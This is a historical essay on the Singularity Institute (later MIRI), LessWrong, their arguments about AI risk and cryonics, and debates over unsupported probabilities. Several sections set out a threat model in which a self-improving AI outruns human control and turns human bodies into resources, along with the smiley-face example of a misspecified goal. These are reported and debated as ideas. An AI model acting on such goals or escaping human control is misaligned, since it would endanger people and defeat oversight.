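# How the Singularity Institute and LessWrong argued over AI risk, cryonics and unsupported probabilities

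## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and their two unusual causes, 2000 to 2009

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that worked for most of its existence on how to make very advanced AI safe. A community of readers and writers grew up around it, first on a mailing list, then on the blog Overcoming Bias, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality. Many of them held two views that most people find strange: that an AI more intelligent than its makers could wipe out humanity, and that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, was worth paying for. They argued for both with probabilities, and critics inside and outside the community asked where the probabilities came from.

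### From building AI quickly to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who never attended college, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Accounts of its original purpose differ slightly. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission in its early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was the Institute's word for an AI whose goals agree with human values. But MIRI, as the Institute now calls itself, writes in its history that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

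Both can be true, because at that stage Yudkowsky thought of friendliness as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 blog post, he recalls thinking in 2001 that one should prefer a design known to be Friendly, just to be sure. He did not yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything in its reach into something worthless. An unfinished science-fiction story convinced him that it could. Its plot needed a device that forced events towards a certain outcome without thinking. By comparing this device with human intelligence and natural selection, he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that confines the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good. He then looked back at his 1997 AI design and concluded that it would have wiped out the human species and filled its surroundings with generic tools,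 such as computers with no programs to run.

By late 2002, as Yudkowsky (2008) tells it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he knew he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, which even claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake, but they would not have saved anyone. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. His critics would press him for years on the separate question of how much proof someone needs to offer when warning of a danger.

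This account relies on memory, and Yudkowsky admits he is unsure of the order of events and even the year. A commenter under the 2008 post placed the change about a year earlier, around the time of *Creating Friendly AI*, the long design document the Institute published in 2001. MIRI's history gives the date only as "2000-2003".

The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The following winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and from 2006 the Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. According to its announcement (MIRI, 2013), it chose the bland name Machine Intelligence Research Institute because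 researchers had said in market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

The discussion also moved from a mailing list to blogs. The first email on the list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), was sent in February 2000, some months before the Institute existed. Its subscribers discussed superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to go beyond human limits. In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His essays there on reasoning, probability and AI, which readers call the Sequences, led to the opening of LessWrong in 2009. People had joined SL4 because they already cared about superintelligence, whereas blog readers could come for the essays on bias and encounter the claim about AI later, after the essays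 had taught them to ask for evidence.

### The claim about AI

Yudkowsky has put the claim in different ways over the years. The version he gave the science journalist John Horgan, which appears in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, comes down to roughly this:

1. People will at some point build an AI that can do computer science about as well as they can.
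2. That AI can improve its own design, and each improvement may help it find the next, until it is far more capable than any human. This is the intelligence explosion.
3. Past that point people can neither stop it nor bargain with it.
4. Its goals will be good for people only if its designers knew how to make them so, and that takes hard work which nobody has yet done.
5. An AI with almost any other goal has a use for matter and energy, including the atoms in human bodies.

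Yudkowsky treats step 2 as a factual question about algorithms. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find another that is k times as large. If k stays at 0.5, the improvements never add up to more than twice the first, and the process peters out. If k stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement alone is about 38 times as large as the first.

Steps 4 and 5 do not involve malice, though people new to the argument tend to think they do. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

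### An early critic

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the Institute's reasoning well before the blogs existed. On 9 May 2003 he posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and another mailing list (Hibbard, 2003). He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them corporate and governmental values unless a public movement forced regulation. He objected that the Institute's guidelines left this out and relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

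Yudkowsky (2003) answered within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He accepted the criticism about undefined words, calling the Institute's theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing it was alarming that he had no full specification. He conceded nothing on politics and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's proposals needed, among them that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He was concerned about AIs that "go FOOM", his slang for a very fast intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Hibbard quotes in a message of 26 May 2003, thought the root of the quarrel was that one side believed in a sudden "hard takeoff" and the other in a gradual approach to true AI.

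Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name a single enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard replied on 29 May that his case rested on how probable unsafe AI was without regulation, not on having all the answers about how to regulate. He later supplied a draft. His political point has held up better than the response to it. MIRI now expects "the leading companies" to build superintelligence first if nobody stops them, and in 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent that.

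Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about how to design an AI's goals. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and hard-wiring the result as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, since a superintelligence would surely not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that an AI does not inspect its code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI is the code. During training it cannot make tiny smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them, and by the time it can, correction comes too late. An AI could understand what people meant without having that as its goal. Hibbard had by then revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning from people what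 counts as happiness, but Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and he returned to the case in a 2008 post, *Magical Categories*.

In the same email, Yudkowsky explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the editors of his book chapter wanted him to quote named opponents, and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Most of the others had made their arguments in conversation or on email lists. The Institute's own side was not much better documented. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) noted that the Institute planned to prove mathematically that an AI's goals would stay fixed as the AI changed, but had published no details. The lack of documentation predated the 2010 complaint that nobody could find the argument for AI risk written down in one place.

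### Cryonics, and why the two causes went together

Cryonics means preserving a person's body or brain at very low temperature after legal death. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way. Supporters hope that future technology will repair both the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. Yudkowsky and Hanson both recommended cryonics, and Hanson also gave a numerical estimate of the odds.

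Cryonics and AI risk overlapped partly because they attracted some of the same people. The transhumanist mailing lists where Yudkowsky posted his early plans for AI also drew people who wanted to live much longer, and in 2005 the Institute gave presentations at the Immortality Institute's Life Extension Conference. Both causes also involve an unusual commitment of money or a career now, based on an argument about technology that does not exist yet. No trial or accident statistics can settle either argument in advance, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Someone who has learned to follow one of these arguments will find the other less outlandish.

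The two causes are still separable. Cryonics depends on powerful future technology and on future people being willing to use it on the frozen. It does not require an intelligence explosion, and Hanson, who supported cryonics, doubted there would be one.

### The vocabulary of probability

With no past cases to count, the community relied on subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes a claim. Bostrom defends using it for unprecedented dangers with the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that yet, so there was a risk given what people knew, and they had nothing better than their own estimate to act on.

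A subjective probability can still be a bad one. The usual check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. Yudkowsky (2005), in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, writes that you should say "98 per cent" only if you could answer a hundred independent questions of equal difficulty and be wrong about twice. Someone who says "90 per cent" and is right seven times in ten is poorly calibrated. So is someone who says "98 per cent" a thousand times and is wrong only five times, because they should have said 99.5. Checking calibration requires a series of similar questions, and there is no such series for human extinction. At most, one can check the same forecaster's record on other subjects. People disagreed about whether to state a number at all in such cases, and Yudkowsky sometimes advised against it.

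Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Yudkowsky's essay, a light flashes blue 30 per cent of the time, green 20 per cent and red 50 per cent. A player who receives 40 cents for blue, 50 for green and 10 for red can expect 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 cents a round. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. When the stakes are as large as the whole human future, even an outcome with a very small probability can dominate the calculation, so it matters a great deal whether that probability has any support.

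The shape of an argument matters as well. A conjunctive argument needs every step to hold, so its probability is the product of the steps. Six steps at 80 per cent each sound solid, but together they come to

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 per cent. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work. With three independent routes at 30 per cent each, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, which leaves about 66 per cent that at least one holds.

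*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter on the psychology of risk, reports that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90 per cent, will all happen (it is 48 per cent). They also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each with a probability of 10 per cent, will happen (52 per cent). Adding detail can make an event seem more probable when it is actually less so. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 89 per cent of 88 undergraduates ranked it more probable that a woman called Linda was a bank teller *and* a feminist than that she was a bank teller, though the first cannot be more probable than the second. Yudkowsky concluded that human extinction is a disjunctive event, because any one of many causes would be enough, while reassurances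 of the form "we are safe because of A, B, C, D and E" are often conjunctive.

Both calculations depend on conditions that are easy to forget. Each 80 per cent has to be the probability of that step *given* that the earlier ones hold, and a person who judges the steps in isolation can get a product that is much too low. The 66 per cent assumes that the routes are independent. If all three rest on one shared assumption, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure can fall as low as 30 per cent. The five steps of the AI claim look conjunctive as stated, and at 80 per cent each would come to 33 per cent. A defender can reply that there are many ways for an AI to become powerful and many ways to get its goals wrong, which makes the argument look more disjunctive. Much of the later disagreement over numbers was about which of these structures the argument had.

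### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about the intelligence explosion, and whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it outran the rest of the world. Hanson expected something more like the farming and industrial revolutions. In Scott Alexander's summary of this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each advance gives others something to build on.

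Hanson opened with a thought experiment, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), about an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can suddenly take over most industries. The possible gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Hanson asked what it would take to convince readers that UberTool had even that tiny chance.

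Hanson compared the idea of a local takeoff with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that built such tools, and in 1968 they showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. This was his main reason for doubting a local takeoff, since a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would face the same shortage of insights. He added that competitors copy the leader when information leaks, and that this was why farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier transitions.

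Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had never fully closed, because better tools did not give the team better brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the intelligence that does the inventing. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, he compared this to reinvesting interest. Someone who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount every year, y = m × t, while someone who reinvests it gains in proportion to the current total, dy/dt = m × y, and grows exponentially. He argued that when a chain of such processes feeds back into itself, it should either peter out or go FOOM. Growth would stay at a pace humans could follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he saw no reason to expect. He drew weaker support from evolution, where a fairly small biological change separates chimpanzees from humans, who took over the planet.

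A commenter named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could disclaim any quantitative prediction and still rule out a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where the asteroid will go, and that the range of speeds humans can keep up with is a small keyhole. Another commenter observed that m can take any value and that nothing in the equation separates fast from slow. This is true of the simple equation. Ability doubles every ten years if m is 0.07 a year, and every day if m is 250. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about which values are likely, and the post offers little evidence for one.

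Hanson's method had its own weakness, because someone has to choose the past cases. In a remark that Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side can endlessly offer analogies that suit it. For example, Engelbart's laboratory and the first human brains are both precedents for a self-improving AI, but they suggest opposite conclusions.

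Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson wrote a post titled "What Core Argument?". The next chapter in the book is Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why". The two men debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and still did not agree.

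## Whether to put numbers on beliefs that have no data, 2008 to 2013

In July 2008, in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky generally advised readers against making up probabilities without a decent basis for them. He expected this to surprise people, because he had spent well over a year teaching them that probability theory governs all reasoning under uncertainty. He followed his own advice a few months later, when he disclaimed any quantitative prediction in his debate with Hanson on the same blog.

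### "Numbers should come from numbers"

He still accepted the theory. If a person's choices between gambles fit no consistent set of probabilities, an opponent can put together a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that the person will accept and is certain to lose money on. But the laws of probability also apply to people who cannot calculate with them. A baseball player trying to catch a ball does better to trust eyes and legs than to work out a probability for every spot where it might land. And someone who turns a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" has no reason to expect such events to happen one time in a thousand.

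Yudkowsky's rule was "Numbers should come from numbers", by which he meant that a figure deserves to be called a probability when a numerical procedure, such as counting past cases, produced it. He accepted that putting numbers on feelings can help a person notice an inconsistency, or a conjunction fallacy like the one about Linda the bank teller. He objected to people then multiplying those numbers and acting on the result.

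His example came from a recent conference on global catastrophic risks. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, and some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had argued on several grounds that this could not happen. A speaker at the conference put the chance of an error in their theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more. If there was an error, the speaker gave the collider at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, or an expected loss of 6,500 lives among the 6.5 billion people then alive.

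Yudkowsky would not have objected to someone saying, without figures, that the papers might be wrong and then who knows what might happen. He objected to the figures for three reasons. They made very shaky reasoning look authoritative. They also hid what would follow from applying the same rule elsewhere. He would rather have debated the general policy of banning physics experiments whenever nobody can be certain of the safety argument, because people would then remember more of the relevant history. Finally, the figures made it seem that one more reassuring physics paper could change the answer, when no paper can ever remove the possibility that the analysis is wrong. He suspected the speakers would have made up the same numbers whatever physicists had published, and he put the probability of this at 75 per cent. The 75 per cent was probably a joke, but one commenter found it useful because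 they had assumed Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

He also admitted to an inconsistency. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies that he put the collider's risk above one in a million. He declined to adjust either judgement just to make them agree, since that would not make them more accurate.

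One commenter showed how bad the inconsistency was by imagining a million statements that Yudkowsky trusts as much as the one about the collider. Someone will pick one at random and destroy the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of the million to be false, so he would rather face the lottery machine. But if he knew which statement had been picked, he would rather rely on that statement, whichever it was. Making that choice in all million cases returns him to the gamble he first rejected. Another reader partly excused the inconsistency, arguing that a doomsday lottery is frightening at any odds because someone must have built a machine that can destroy the world, and machines sometimes switch on by accident.

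Hanson disagreed with the rule. He wrote in the comments that most of his reasoning about social questions did not begin with concrete numbers, so the rule would forbid him from putting figures on most of what he thought about. He recommended picking an arbitrary number and revising it as soon as it fitted badly with his other numbers, because being forced to choose figures exposes errors. The danger he saw was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. Another commenter thought anchoring was a reason to reject this method, because if people cannot overcome it, they should not start from an arbitrary figure.

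### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Yudkowsky did not name the speaker. The same division of errors into theory, model and calculations organises a paper that three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released that October. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have really given the probability of catastrophe on the condition that their argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

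P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that even a flawed argument would leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

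The correction matters only when the first figure is tiny, since the same flaw rate hardly changes an estimate of 10 per cent. It also depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. With the report's figure still at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
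|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues had some data on the chance of a flaw, which partly meets Yudkowsky's rule. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These rates are loose proxies for the chance of a flaw in a physics paper. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound, because journals retract only for serious flaws that other scientists notice, but they acknowledge that the hard sciences may go wrong less often.

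Their best evidence comes from an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Part of the case for its safety was that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence about the odds, because nobody could be around to observe a destroyed Earth. So experts do miss flaws in arguments of this kind. But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. Because correcting the flaw revealed no serious danger, the case is also a reason to keep P(X|not A) low.

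Nobody had comparable data for the second quantity, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues called it the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculated how low it would have to be rather than asserting a value. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, dividing by a world population of 6.5 billion gives a ceiling of about 1.5 in 10 million for the second term of the formula. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must stay below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to claim so low a figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

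This argument is more careful than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the second figure is small enough. But a physicist could fairly say that 0.15 per cent is already enormous for a disaster that no accepted theory predicts, and the formula can't be used to determine who is right.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at the catastrophic risks conference of probabilities below 10^-40. No one can be that sure of having made no mistake, so such a figure gives the risk only if the calculation behind it is correct.

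Ord and colleagues also had an answer to Yudkowsky's claim that no paper could ever help, which was that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. Mangano and Steven Giddings had built their 2008 analysis in layers. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that argument failed too, any dangerous kind of black hole would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, yet those stars have survived. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. These three share a good deal of physics, so the chance would be higher than that, but Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that more analysis makes no difference.

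He had a better point about the speakers' habits. The method has no rule for how far to lower a made-up probability of 1 in 1,000 after reading a good new paper.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the 10 per cent chance that it is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million. They answered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil by arguing that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel.

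### An election forecast and a creationist's odds

Scott Alexander, posting on LessWrong as Yvain, reached much the same conclusion in December 2010 in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, and a commenter pointed out the resemblance to the Oxford paper. Alexander imagined that the polling site FiveThirtyEight had a model that gave an election's incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Even with no other information, he would be much less confident than that, because mistakes by political scientists, bugs in the code, and staff publishing the two candidates' figures the wrong way round all happen more often than once in a billion times.

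One objection was that the mistake could equally well have made the model too cautious. Alexander replied that people need evidence to move from their starting estimate, and a broken model provides none. An insane person's report that an angel has promised the incumbent a billion-to-one victory, for example, should not change the estimate. If the incumbent's chance of losing starts at 50 per cent and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is worthless, the chance of losing is roughly 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

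Lotteries are different because doubts about the draw do not raise the chance that a given ticket wins. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance is one in a billion, and a rigged lottery is no more likely to favour him than anyone else. In the Oxford formula, P(X|not A) is still one in a billion.

That month, a LessWrong thread on Pascal's mugging, the puzzle of tiny chances of vast payoffs, had led to another debate about the collider. One commenter used cosmic rays to estimate the risk at 1 in 10^25. Alexander noted that this simple version of the argument had a known gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might be moving fast enough to pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. Giddings and Mangano had needed evidence from the stars to close this gap. Alexander wrote that if a person is 99 per cent sure an argument is sound, it can reduce the probability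 of disaster by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the probability the argument itself gives.

Alexander found the clearest case on a creationist website. Its writer calculated that the proteins of a living cell had 1 chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together at random, and took the inverse as the odds that God had made the cell. Alexander called this "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been". He was willing to believe the arithmetic, but the writer had left out the chance that the calculation was irrelevant to how life began, as it would be if cells developed in stages. A commenter identified the fault more exactly, saying that it was legitimate to update on the evidence but false to assume that without a designer cells could arise only by pure chance. If that assumption has even a 1 per cent chance of being false, the calculation no longer supports odds with four million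 zeros.

### The case for more certainty

Eleven months before Alexander's post, a LessWrong user called komponisto (2010) argued in *Advancing Certainty* that the community worried too much about overconfidence. He thought Yudkowsky's image of making a million statements was misleading, because anyone who imagines making a pronouncement every ten seconds for months also imagines getting tired. He asked readers to picture instead a computer that holds their model of the world, reads the evidence from thousands of criminal trials and prints its verdicts within seconds or minutes. He argued that a probability measures the strength of the evidence, so fatigue and modesty should not affect it.

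People who distrusted very small probabilities often cited Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist who underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. komponisto answered that scientists have found Kelvin's mistake and can avoid it. Doubt about a model needs reasons like any other belief, and "science has been wrong before" becomes a weaker reason each time someone finds out why.

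On the collider, he thought the greater danger was privileging the hypothesis, which means giving one possibility serious attention without evidence that favors it over countless others. A comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 post had described the same problem. The probabilities of incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1, so a person who can invent more than a million incompatible stories cannot give each of them one chance in a million. But hardly anyone is right a million times in a row, which makes lower probabilities hard to justify.

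*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, from the American charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the habit komponisto was attacking as a rule of thumb: any model might be flawed, so a probability below one in a million for a debatable claim is generally a sign of extreme confidence. Some of his commenters defended a limit of this kind. One argued that a brain that makes one error in every 100,000 calculations should never assign a probability below 1 in 100,000. Lotteries are again the counterexample, because by that standard nobody could be sure enough of losing to turn down a ticket. Another commenter pointed out that discovering a calculation was wrong is no evidence for the opposite conclusion, and that one should go back to whatever belief was reasonable before doing it.

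Alexander discussed Kelvin in the comments under his own post. He argued that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin's mistakes belongs in the same class as earlier scientists who had learned from their predecessors' mistakes, and that this class may well include Kelvin. He proposed checking whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the physics of 2000 better than those of 1850 predicted the physics of 1900. He also mentioned a quiz he had taken the day before, in which he got 2 answers out of 10 wrong at a stated confidence of 96 per cent. That is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly about 6 per cent of the time.

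komponisto replied that hardly anyone on LessWrong would give a political candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion. What he did see was people calling one in ten billion too low a probability that God exists, with nothing behind the complaint except a general worry about human error. (Earlier that year a critic's one-in-a-billion estimate of Yudkowsky's own prospects had started a similar quarrel.) He feared that Alexander's post, though he could find little in it to dispute, would be ammunition for such people.

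His fear was reasonable, and the Oxford formula shows why both men could be right. Alexander was talking about P(not A), the chance that the argument is wrong, which is rarely below one in a thousand for a complicated argument. komponisto was talking about P(X|not A), the chance that the event happens if the argument is wrong. If the election model is broken, the incumbent's chance of winning returns to 50 per cent. If an argument against some baseless story is broken, the story's probability returns to what was warranted before anyone argued about it, which may be almost zero. People who raise a tiny probability to one in a million just because arguments can fail have assumed a value for P(X|not A) without noticing. The collider was hard because nobody could agree whether it was more like the election or the baseless story.

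### The Irrationality Game

In 2010 LessWrong also held a contest, The Irrationality Game. Players posted a belief with their confidence in it, and readers voted it *up* if they disagreed, so that the belief the community found least reasonable would win. An entry about flying saucers, held with 95 per cent confidence, did very well. A commenter called Vladimir_M claimed that putting numerical probabilities on common-sense beliefs is meaningless, except perhaps as a vague figure of speech, and gave his confidence in words, as "Absolutely certain".

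He argued that the brain reaches common-sense judgements by processes nobody can inspect, and produces only a rough feeling of certainty. One way to get a number is to translate that feeling into a figure, which is arbitrary and adds nothing to saying "very likely". The other is to do a calculation that has little to do with how the brain reached its judgement, and then attach the result to that judgement. He made exceptions for sound scientific models and for people who make the same kind of judgement so often that they know how frequently they are right.

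komponisto asked him what exactly was wrong with a probability of 0.001, and defended one. He had given that figure for the guilt of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murdering her flatmate. He started from a homicide rate of about 1 in 1,000, divided by ten because people like Knox seldom kill, and then allowed the evidence in the case to raise the result tenfold at most:

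0.001 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.001.

Anyone who disagreed could say which factor was wrong, for instance by arguing that one piece of evidence alone was worth a factor of more than ten. Vladimir_M replied that the first factor might come from crime statistics, but the last just put a number on an existing feeling of near-certainty, and nobody could say how likely the whole scheme was to be wrong. Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015. The ruling fits komponisto's estimate, but a single case is hard to score, because the ruling would fit an estimate of 0.1 nearly as well.

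Another participant argued that such numbers have content because they constrain each other. For example, someone who gives the Democrats a 40 per cent chance of keeping the House and the Republicans a 70 per cent chance of winning it has made a mistake that anyone can demonstrate. Vladimir_M answered that a wild guess at an asteroid's mass also constrains its size and density, but is still a wild guess. He was right that making numbers consistent with each other does not connect them with the world.

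Vladimir_M conceded that numbers can help people communicate, and he agreed to drop the word "vague" from his claim. If one person says a project will probably fail, a second asks whether that means 90 per cent, and the first says it is more like 80, the second person has learned something. Another commenter estimated that ordinary speech has three to five grades of certainty, while people who talk in percentages use ten or twenty. Alexander was still making this argument in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Vladimir_M also accepted that racecourse bookmakers probably turn intuition into workable odds, though he considered them rare exceptions.

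The example of bookmakers weakens his position more than he acknowledged. Bookmakers are good at estimating probabilities because they set odds constantly and lose money when they are wrong, and anyone who writes down enough forecasts can keep the same kind of record. A habit of giving numbers can therefore be tested against outcomes, even when a single number barely can. But such a record is weak evidence of how well someone can estimate the probability of a one-off event decades away.

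### Made-up statistics

Alexander (2013) wrote the fullest defence of invented figures in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, published on 2 May. It begins with a probability class in which the teacher asked a student to suppose that a computer had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in a given month. The student refused because he would be making the number up. Alexander thought that even a made-up 5 per cent reflects a true belief, that computers seldom break in any given month, and that the guess would still be much better than no information if the real figure were 20 per cent.

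But he recognised that serious opponents want to use intuition, which is harder to beat than no information at all. He answered that intuition can be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. In one experiment, people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Most doctors estimate that a woman with a positive mammogram has about an 80 per cent chance of having breast cancer, when the correct figure is 7.8 per cent.

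The mammogram problem shows how much error a calculation can absorb. In its usual form 1 per cent of the women have cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Now suppose that a doctor has forgotten the first figure and guesses 3 per cent. She gets

(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.096) ≈ 0.20.

Her answer of 20 per cent is too high, but it is far closer than the typical doctor's intuitive answer of 80 per cent. She would have to guess that about a third of all women have breast cancer for her calculation to be as wrong as the doctor's intuition.

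Alexander did not want the result of such a calculation to settle the question. Invented figures can lead a person to give everything to a cult through Pascal's mugging, a mistake that gut feeling is good at preventing. He recommended the figures as a second opinion because calculating with them, though it involves no common sense, leads to different mistakes than gut feeling does.

The doctor does well because she has to invent only one of three numbers and nobody disputes how to combine them. With the collider, nobody could measure the quantity that decides the answer, and a different guess at it moves the result from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. Estimates for AI catastrophe and cryonics are closer to the collider than to the mammogram. Yudkowsky's warning about false authority therefore applies to them, and Alexander does not answer it in his essay, because arithmetic that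 corrects a person's neglect of scale still cannot supply a missing measurement.

Yudkowsky's advice stops working when people have to make a decision, as CERN did when it had to switch the machine on or leave it off. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing else to work with. Yudkowsky's own proposal, to debate the general rule about risky experiments, amounts to asking how often such arguments have failed before, which is what Ord and colleagues were trying to count. Someone who decides by feeling has weighed the same odds in private, whereas if komponisto's estimate of 0.001 was wrong, a critic could at least find the factor responsible.

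## The case for cryonics and the search for its critics, 2008 to 2010

On 12 December 2008, during their argument about how fast an AI could improve itself, Hanson and Yudkowsky each told the readers of Overcoming Bias to sign up for cryonics. In *We Agree*, Hanson reasoned that most people who die have an intact brain until the rest of the body fails, and that a body in liquid nitrogen hardly changes for thousands of years. If freezing leaves the information in the brain readable and people ever achieve whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program), frozen people could live again as emulations. He thought both conditions more likely than not.

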